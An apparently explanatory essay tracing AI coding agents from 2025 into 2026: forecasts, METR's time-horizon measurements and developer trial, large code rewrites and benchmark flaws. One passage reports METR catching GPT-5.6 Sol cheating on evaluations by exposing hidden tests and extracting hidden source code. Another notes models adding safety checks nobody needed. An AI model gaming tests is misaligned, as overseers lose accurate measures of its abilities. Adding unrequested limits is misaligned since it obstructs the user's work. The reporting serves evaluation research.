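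They defended using judgment where data did not exist, arguing that leaving out an important factor is also a guess. They also defended the accelerating curve, arguing that an agent that can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills to do a 1,000-year task, whereas going from one day to ten may require many. titotal doubted this even for people, because beginners can get through a week-long job by following tutorials but need experience for a year-long one.

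The objection about running the formula backwards concerned a part of the code where Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in December 2025. In their example, AI should have been multiplying the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.87 halfway to the Superhuman Coder, but the code used 3.06. The bug had made the model's median about nine months earlier. The intended formula never falls below 1, so it does not produce the implausibly slow past progress that titotal had noticed.

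titotal was right that the model gave little independent support for 2027. Its dates depended heavily on the shape of a curve that the authors had chosen by intuition. That does not make 2027 wrong, and titotal offered no date instead, only six illustrative curves on which the milestone arrived anywhere from within a year to never. The dispute also hardly affects the scenario's predictions for 2025, which did not depend on this model.

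### The AI 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Their predictions can be compared with the views of one small team. Dean and Lifland also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

| Measure | Level given at the start of the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | Capability |
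| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | Capability |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | Capability |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | Capability |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | Capability |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | Deployment |

The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. The organisers recruited them through social media, a mailing list and their own networks. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% reported some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

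Even this group was more cautious than *AI 2027*. The scenario projected that agents would score 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025, while the median respondent expected 60% by December. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario projected 85% by mid-2025, and the survey forecast was 88% by December.

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and people who answered afterwards were generally more optimistic. The announcement also made it unclear which SWE-bench Verified score to use as the starting point. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score because, by their account, it was the best of five attempts at each problem. Programmers fixing real bugs usually have no hidden tests to identify the best of five attempts.

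Revenue is only a rough measure of deployment. It shows that customers pay for AI, but not whether they are paying for agents or chatbots, or whether they use the work the AI produces.

### What company leaders predicted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known deployment forecast in January 2025. He wrote in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025) that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". He did not say how large a material change would be or how many companies it would have to affect.

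Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said that in 2025 ChatGPT would do things for people such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms (Newport, 2026, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*). These are jobs for computer-use agents, which *AI 2027* predicted would struggle.

Fortune (2025) reports that in March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months (June to September 2025) and might be "writing essentially all of the code" within 12 months (March 2026). He expected programmers to keep specifying what the software should do.

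This forecast is also about deployment, because it depends on how many programmers hand their coding to AI. Amodei did not make clear whose code he meant. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* uses what it calls a charitable reading, that he meant Anthropic's own code. Read literally, the forecast would have required nearly every software company in the world to change how it worked within six months.

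The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of autonomy. A programmer who accepts autocomplete suggestions all day may produce a program that is 90% AI-written without using an agent. The other 10% may contain the decisions that took most of the thought.

### The case for slow adoption

Two Princeton computer scientists made the main opposing case in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They argued that AI's economic effects would take decades, as those of electricity and the internet had, though they did not deny that AI was improving quickly.

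"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and spreading those products through the economy. Each stage has its own pace, and the last depends on how fast people and organisations can change. Electric motors did not clearly affect productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had also redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work.

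Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Hospitals, for example, have good reason to be slow to trust new software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One company's product performed well in its developer's tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms.

They also doubt that test scores show how useful a system is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' work does not consist of answering exam questions. Figures on how many people use AI can mislead too. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

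This forecast is almost entirely about deployment, and it doesn't include a benchmark score or a year. It is compatible with very high scores on SWE-bench Verified, but rapid and intensive use across many industries would count against it. It therefore conflicts much more directly with what Altman and Amodei said than with the first two years of *AI 2027*, in which capability also advances faster than use.

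The deeper disagreement with *AI 2027* is over whether widespread adoption matters. The scenario requires only one company to adopt agents thoroughly. That company builds the agents, employs expert programmers and can test most of the agents' work automatically, so the barriers to adoption are much weaker there than in hospitals and factories. If agents can take over AI research inside such a company, slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent the acceleration that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, though it could still delay the effects on everyone else.

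## From assistant to delegated worker, mid-2025 to the end of 2025

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, programmers mostly used AI by accepting suggestions in a code editor or copying code from a chat window. Seven weeks later, they could also hand a task to one of several agents, which would work on it in the background and return a finished change. OpenAI released Codex on 16 May, GitHub its Copilot coding agent on 19 May and Google its agent Jules on 20 May, all as previews or test versions. Anthropic followed on 22 May with the full release of Claude Code. Devin had worked in much the same way since 2024, but now the largest companies in the field offered such agents too.

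### How a programmer hands over a task

If the owner of the shop with the faulty discount gave the repair to one of these agents, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The developer assigns the task. In Codex this means typing a request and clicking "Code". With GitHub's agent, the developer can assign an existing bug report to Copilot, just as they would to a colleague.
2. The service copies the whole project to a separate computer in the cloud, so the developer's own files stay as they are.
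3. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Jules first presents a plan, which the developer can change.
4. The agent returns the change. Codex attaches test results and a log of its commands. GitHub's agent puts its work in a draft pull request and adds to it as it goes.
5. A person reads the change and then accepts it, rejects it or asks for corrections. A comment on the pull request sends GitHub's agent back to work.

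According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), a task usually took 1 to 30 minutes. At launch, users could not correct Codex while it worked, and delegating a job took longer than editing the code interactively. OpenAI therefore advised people to give well-defined tasks to several agents at once, since a programmer who is busy with something else loses little time waiting for a slow agent.

The companies moved most human control to the end of the job and restricted what the agent could do before then. OpenAI cut off Codex's internet access during tasks, although from June users could switch it on. GitHub let its agent visit only sites on a trusted list and change only the branches (separate lines of work) it had created. The developer who requested a change could not approve it.

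The companies recommended these agents for fairly modest work. GitHub (2025) suggested tasks of "low-to-medium complexity" in projects with good tests, and OpenAI's engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive jobs such as renaming things and writing tests.

Claude Code normally ran in the programmer's terminal and edited the programmer's files directly. The full release could also run jobs in the background through GitHub, where a programmer could ask it to answer a reviewer's comments or fix a failed check. Anthropic reported that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, had left the new Claude Opus 4 to work on its own for seven hours restructuring an open-source program. Anthropic did not say how much of the result Rakuten kept.

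Access widened over the rest of the year. Jules left its test phase in August. By then, users had publicly shared more than 140,000 code improvements made with it, according to Google's *Jules, our asynchronous coding agent, is now available for everyone*. GitHub opened its agent to all paying Copilot subscribers in September. Some programmers had already changed how they worked. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) recalled that by June he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off" and felt like the manager of a virtual intern.

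| | Typical use, end of 2024 | Typical use, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of task | A few lines or one function | A bug fix, feature or clean-up across several files |
| Longest 50% time horizon | 39 minutes (o1) | Nearly 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Unattended running time | Seconds | About 45 seconds for a median Claude Code turn, 1 to 30 minutes for a Codex task, occasionally hours |
| Place of work | The programmer's editor or a chat window | The programmer's terminal, or a copy of the project in the cloud |
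| Point of human approval | Each suggestion, before it goes into the program | The finished change, before it joins the main project |

The last row describes the background agents. Claude Code still asked for permission at each step unless the user turned this off.

### How long people left agents alone

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, published in February 2026, provides the best evidence of how people used this new freedom. Anthropic could follow whole Claude Code sessions, and timed each turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. For its business customers, the company had only the sample of nearly a million separate tool requests, which it could not group into sessions. Claude classified the material because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading it.

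The median turn hardly changed in length, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic concluded that its models could already work alone for longer than people let them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

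Claude often stopped to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of these stops, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or to supply technical information it lacked.

The business data suggest that people supervised difficult work less closely than easy work. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool requests on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line, but only 67% of those on highly complex tasks. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

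Turn length is an ambiguous measure because faster models shorten turns, harder tasks lengthen them, and the user base was changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of Claude Code users was doubling and many users were returning from holiday projects to ordinary work. The study also covers only one company's models and, for turn length, only interactive sessions.

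Anthropic bases its case for an overhang partly on a comparison between the longest 0.1% of turns and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. It puts the turns at about 42 minutes in this comparison and METR's estimate at nearly five hours, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. The comparison adds very little support, because METR's figure is the time a person would need, not the time the agent runs. The smooth growth between model releases is better evidence, though product improvements could also have caused it.

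### The slow uptake of ChatGPT agent

In July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a computer-use agent for jobs such as buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information reported in January 2026 that the agent's weekly users peaked at four million around the launch, or 11% of the people then paying for ChatGPT, and fell below one million within a few months. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 68 million people, would use it.

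A person familiar with the project told The Information that people did not know what to do with a general agent that used a browser. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent was slow and unreliable and had security problems. OpenAI turned to narrower products with an obvious purpose, such as one for researching what to buy. Programmers have little trouble finding work for an agent, since most software projects already keep a list of bugs and requests they can assign to it.

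Perplexity, an AI search company, had a similar product in its Comet browser. Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analysed hundreds of millions of interactions with it and found that early adopters, people in richer and better-educated countries, and people in digital or knowledge-based jobs used it more.

Coding agents were not yet widespread in mid-2025 either. Axios reports that in August 2025 almost none of the people using ChatGPT or Codex at organisations outside OpenAI used Codex. Codex's share then rose to about 17% by June 2026, while ChatGPT agent lost most of its users.

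### METR's randomised trial

Greater use does not show that agents save time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this at METR with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

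Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs and feature requests, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, and AI was allowed on 136 of them. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long they worked on each task, including any corrections after another developer's review.

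Earlier studies had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise without any more work getting done. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before random assignment and measuring only how long they took.

| | Effect of allowing AI on working time | A 60-minute task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 37 minutes |
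| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The developers thought that AI had reduced the time they needed by a fifth, but it had increased it by 19%. Their forecasts predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longest, so they were not bad at estimating in general. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers estimated that the tasks that allowed AI were slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

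METR's staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The models were unreliable and did not follow the projects' unwritten conventions. The developers also expected too much of AI, which may have led them to use it when it did not help.

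Becker and colleagues left open the possibility that inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and the developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Becker and colleagues also could not rule out that heavy AI users had avoided the study because it would make them do some of their work without AI. Some participants said that AI made the work less tiring, so they may have been willing to give up some speed.

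The study found evidence against several other explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used a familiar kind of editor were also slowed down, and only 3 of 54 recordings showed a developer using AI when it was forbidden.

The trial is strong evidence about experts working on mature programs they know well, but weak evidence about other programmers. In an earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, AI made programmers 56% faster at writing a basic web server, a small new program of a kind common in training data. In METR's earlier time horizon study, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers, so an agent can be much faster than a newcomer without being useful to a maintainer.

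The trial also tested AI that developers mostly supervised as they worked, so it did not measure what developers would gain by sending tasks to background agents. METR had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often, without help, get the main part of a task right on some of the same projects. But the agents usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a person would have had to finish the job.

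### Growing doubts about the pace

Some people who had expected very fast progress became more cautious during the year. In August, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that he had thought a 50% time horizon of eight hours was plausible by then. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but this had not produced a very large jump in capabilities.

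Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 days over the longer run. He suspected that the 2025 figure reflected a one-off gain from o3, and he expected a doubling time of around 170 days over the next two years.

He lowered his probability that AI would be able to do all of an AI company's research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. He thought that to meet that date, agents would probably need to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require the horizon to double every 96 days. Even then, he expected that automating the engineering side of AI research would probably take more than a year, and automating the rest another 3 to 18 months. His estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, because steady progress in 2025 also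 made an early plateau less likely.

In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had argued that big companies were holding back because it was hard to get anything like ordinary human labour out of language models, not because they were stubborn. Andrej Karpathy went further in October, telling Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that this would be the decade of agents, not the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern, and he thought current models lacked the necessary intelligence, could not use a computer well and did not remember what people taught them.

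Karpathy had just spent about a month writing nanochat, an 8,000-line program that covers every stage of building a small chatbot. Agents had been little help. He had written his own code for combining results from eight graphics chips, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard method. They also added safety checks he did not need. He did find agents useful for routine code and for rewriting part of the program in Rust, a language he did not know well. For the Rust rewrite, he had a version he understood and tests to check the new one against.

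Karpathy's experience resembles METR's findings, since he too was an expert working on unusual code with assumptions that the models did not pick up. It also bears on *AI 2027*, in which agents speed up AI research. He told Patel that he expected progress to take longer partly because models were bad at writing code nobody had written before.

Part of the disagreement was about definitions. Willison (2025), who had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before, pointed out in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that Karpathy's definition was stricter than his own. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thought the label was defensible for coding but premature overall.

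### Claude Opus 4.5 and the change of mood

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, within a week of new models from OpenAI and Google. It solved 80.9% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 in May. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) noted that the chart in Anthropic's announcement exaggerated the model's lead over its rivals because the vertical axis did not start at zero.

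Opus 4.5 also scored higher than any human candidate had on a two-hour test that Anthropic gives to applicants for engineering jobs. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* explains in a footnote that the model made several attempts and a selection method chose among them. With no time limit, the model matched the best human candidate. Anthropic acknowledges that the test does not cover collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years.

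On the day Opus 4.5 was released, Willison (2025) was more struck by how hard it had become to tell new models apart, as he wrote in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Six weeks later, Willison (2026) described Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as "an inflection point" that had suddenly opened up much harder coding problems. LeadDev reported in January 2026 that Gergely Orosz, who writes The Pragmatic Engineer, had called the year-end releases a "tipping point".

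Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. He had been writing about 80% of his code himself and leaving the rest to agents, but in December he noticed that the proportions had reversed, according to Fortune (2026). In February, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with some exceptions.

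Small improvements in reliability matter a lot on long tasks because errors compound, so a gain of eight percentage points on a benchmark could help explain such a reversal. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% raises the chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake from 37% to 61%. A programmer who had to redo most of an agent's work could then keep most of it.

Price may also have contributed. Opus 4.5 cost a third as much per token as earlier Opus models, so people who had been saving Anthropic's best model for special cases could use it routinely.

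The longest turns in Claude Code grew steadily through these months, with no jump when Opus 4.5 came out. This is some evidence against a sudden turning point, although people may take weeks to learn how much they can delegate to a new model. The accounts of a turning point also come mostly from programmers describing their own work, and the developers in METR's trial had been badly wrong about whether AI saved them time. Karpathy is unlikely to be mistaken about who was writing his code, but he could more easily misjudge how much time this saved him. METR was repeating its trial that autumn with about 40 developers, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

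## Coding tasks that would take people days or weeks, 2026

By the end of 2025, the best agents could complete most of METR's tasks, so METR spent 2026 building longer ones and had trouble keeping up. Meanwhile, engineers gave agents much larger jobs, including rewriting whole programs.

### METR's January task set

With *Time Horizon 1.1*, on 29 January 2026, METR expanded the set of tasks behind its time horizons from 170 to 228. Time horizons express difficulty in human working time. METR added 73 tasks, revised 53 and removed 15, mostly because the old versions had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

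METR then calculated new horizons for 14 models, including these:

| Model | 50% horizon, old tasks | 50% horizon, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, later version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 1 hour 34 minutes | 2 hours 1 minute |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

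The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, so the trend became steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time shortened from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024, from 109 days to 89. The models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and acknowledged that it had no strict rule for choosing them. A doubling time measured over a year or two therefore depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

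Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: METR's horizons, an index of many benchmarks and an index of mathematics tests. It did not find strong evidence in the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, so progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up.

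### Why METR could not measure beyond 16 hours

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February, with a horizon of 14.5 hours. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in regularisation, the part of the curve fitting that discourages extreme values, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and does not take the 12-hour figure literally. But Cotra points out that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably.

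On 8 May, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To locate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails as well as plenty that it usually passes. Without the failures, the position of the 50% point depends on extending the curve beyond the data, and small differences in the results then have large effects. Suppose that METR knew only a model's success rate on eight-hour tasks and assumed a slope of 0.7, as in the earlier example:

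| Success rate on eight-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 60% | 12 hours |
| 70% | 19 hours |
| 80% | 32 hours |
| 90% | 70 hours |

In a set of 31 tasks, three more successes raise the success rate by about ten percentage points. Going from 80% to 90% more than doubles the implied horizon, and a few broken tasks or lucky guesses could produce a rise that large.

Errors in the human times add to the problem. ErnestScribbler calculated that if all the times were off by the typical difference in speed between two people, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Task length was still a useful measure, since Nguyen and Fithian found that above 30 minutes, difficulty for the models rose steadily with each doubling of human time.

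The obvious remedy was to write longer tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said that METR must do so. But timing several experts on a month-long task is slow and expensive. A discussion on the LessWrong forum, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, lists alternatives such as observing people's ordinary work and training AI judges to estimate a task's difficulty. Many of these would not produce a figure in human hours, so METR might be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times faster, but not whether a model's horizon is longer than 200 hours.

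### Testing models without a time horizon

METR's next evaluations did not give a time horizon. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on just 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not find the limit. It concluded only that the results were consistent with a roughly steady trend. Mythos 5 still misread some detailed instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered.

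Cheating was a bigger obstacle to measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later that month. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same scaffold. In one task, its interim submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally flags suspicious runs with software and has several people review them, but this model's horizon depended heavily on which cheats they caught and how they scored them. Counting cheats as successes would inflate the result, but counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the tasks without cheating.

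METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly using information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a staff member. It also ran its own tests of open-ended research with a written report, reasoning about conceptual arguments, and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its result in the training contest and what Anthropic had told METR. These evaluations are less independent than the time horizons of 2025. Anthropic could also review and edit the summaries before METR approved the final text.

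### The November update and tasks of judgment

On 20 November METR published results from a new collection of tasks, some of them much longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills that matter for AI research and concluded that those skills were also becoming harder to measure. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task that models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

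This is close to what the earlier measurements predict. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, and growth at that earlier rate would reach 40 hours in about ten and a half months. But most of the human times in the new collection are estimates, so the figure of a working week is much less certain than the one-hour horizons of early 2025, which were based on hundreds of timed attempts.

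METR also added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs for their usefulness in METR's own work. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the models' test designs useful. Faisal reports this too, but also quotes METR's grades, which show that the models had improved a good deal at designing tests. METR rated the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar".

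There are too few judgment tasks to estimate a growth rate from them. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

Tests based on real jobs also produced lower results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Faisal also gives the figures behind Naam's comparison of METR-style estimates with work inside AI companies. At 80% success, the horizon on real work was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

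### MirrorCode and the large rewrites

METR's tasks were still small compared with complete programs, so METR and Epoch AI built a separate benchmark, MirrorCode. The agent receives some test cases and a program that it can run but whose source code it cannot read, and it must write a new program that behaves exactly the same way (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 453*). The benchmark has more than 20 programs to reproduce, including compression and cryptography tools.

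Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. People set up the task, but the agent did the programming alone, and its version was checked against the original program's output. The benchmark's developers guessed that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 working hours. Even 80 hours exceeds the upper end of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon.

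A single success on gotree is not enough to estimate a success rate, and nobody timed an engineer on the task. The agents may also have memorised some of the simpler programs during training. They did not solve the benchmark's larger programs, although their results kept improving as they used more tokens. Even so, the gotree result suggests that how easily an agent can check its work affects its chance of success at least as much as how long the work would take a person.

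*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger, commercial project in which Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had about 535,000 lines, and Claude finished the work in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The existing program and its tests defined what the new version had to do. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, provided another check by rejecting many common memory errors.

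*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust. One engineer, backed by a team, led most of the work and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. Here too, the new version's behaviour could be checked against the old software. The engineer estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. No team attempted the job without AI for comparison, and developers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much time AI saved them. Still, an error as large as theirs would not explain the difference between three and a half months and a year.

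### Why a rewrite is an easy case

Suppose the owner of the shop in the earlier examples wants its software rewritten in another programming language. An agent can run 10,000 past orders through the old and new versions and check that every invoice matches to the penny. When one differs, the agent has the order that exposed the fault and the correct output. It can fix the code and repeat the comparison as often as its budget allows.

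An agent can run the old program to answer questions that would otherwise need a person. For example, nobody has to decide what should happen when a customer cancels half an order, because the agent can run that case and copy the result. The work also divides into parts that agents can replace and test one at a time.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whom Clark quotes, thinks this kind of checking explains why agents can do such long jobs. An agent can get confused or make a bad decision and still finish, because the next test reveals the mistake and the agent can correct it before errors compound as they did in Auto-GPT. Greenblatt tentatively estimated the time horizon on the most favourable tasks of this kind at between a month and several years of human work.

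Comparing the new program with the old one covers only the inputs that somebody tried, and it doesn't show whether programmers will find the new code easy to maintain. It also treats the old program as correct. If the shop's old software wrongly charged £50 instead of £45, a new version that charged £45 would fail the comparison, and one that kept the mistake would pass.

Building something new from a detailed specification is somewhat harder, but agents made progress there too. By March 2026, according to Cotra, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Public standards describe how browsers and C compilers should behave, but most new business software has no such standards.

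### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

A mathematical proof can cover every case a program might face, not just the ones its programmers test. In formal verification, programmers write such a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the last. This used to take so long that few projects attempted it. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

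In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The two companies ran the project, and proof checkers tested the proofs. Some libraries had bugs that made the statement to be proved false, so Claude had to fix them first.

This check is stricter than a comparison with an old program. A proof with a gap fails, however convincing it looks, so a person does not have to follow the argument. People still need to know exactly what the proof establishes. For one library for RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs (those that do one thing at a time) cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and it does not rule out wrong answers.

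The comparison with seL4 overstates the saving somewhat, because the seL4 team proved that its code does everything its specification requires, while the proofs for the 123 libraries establish particular security properties. Still, human specialists working at the old pace could not have produced proofs for 123 libraries in one project.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons: models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

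The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only a fix that closely resembles the original, a model that remembers the original will pass, while a better programmer with a different solution will fail. The best models already scored above 80%, so a gain of a few points could come from better memory instead of better programming.

Poor work can also pass the tests. METR asked maintainers of software projects to review changes that had passed SWE-bench tests, and the maintainers rejected half for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026). If that share held for a model that solved 80% of the problems, maintainers would accept its work on only about 40%. Rejected changes may still be useful, since maintainers often send back human programmers' work too, but someone has to spend time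 reading and repairing them, which the benchmark score doesn't measure.

*FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind Devin, grades a code change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the main version of the program. A change can fix the bug and still fail, for instance by duplicating code the project already has. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

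That score is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, because both the problems and the grading differ. Cognition and Anthropic also both sell coding agents. Still, the best model in a company's own comparison scored below 50% at a time when agents were rewriting programs of half a million lines. Maintainers judge code partly by taste and by their plans for the project, which an agent cannot learn by running a program.

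### How teams of agents divide the work

A program of half a million lines is too long for one agent to work through quickly, and a long history of edits fills its context window. Developers therefore often use several agents, in an arrangement like this:

1. A coordinating agent reads the request, studies the program's structure and divides the job into parts.
2. It gives each part to a worker agent, which has its own context window and its own copy of the project.
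3. The workers edit and test their parts at the same time. Each returns its changes and a short summary, so the coordinator does not have to process every step.
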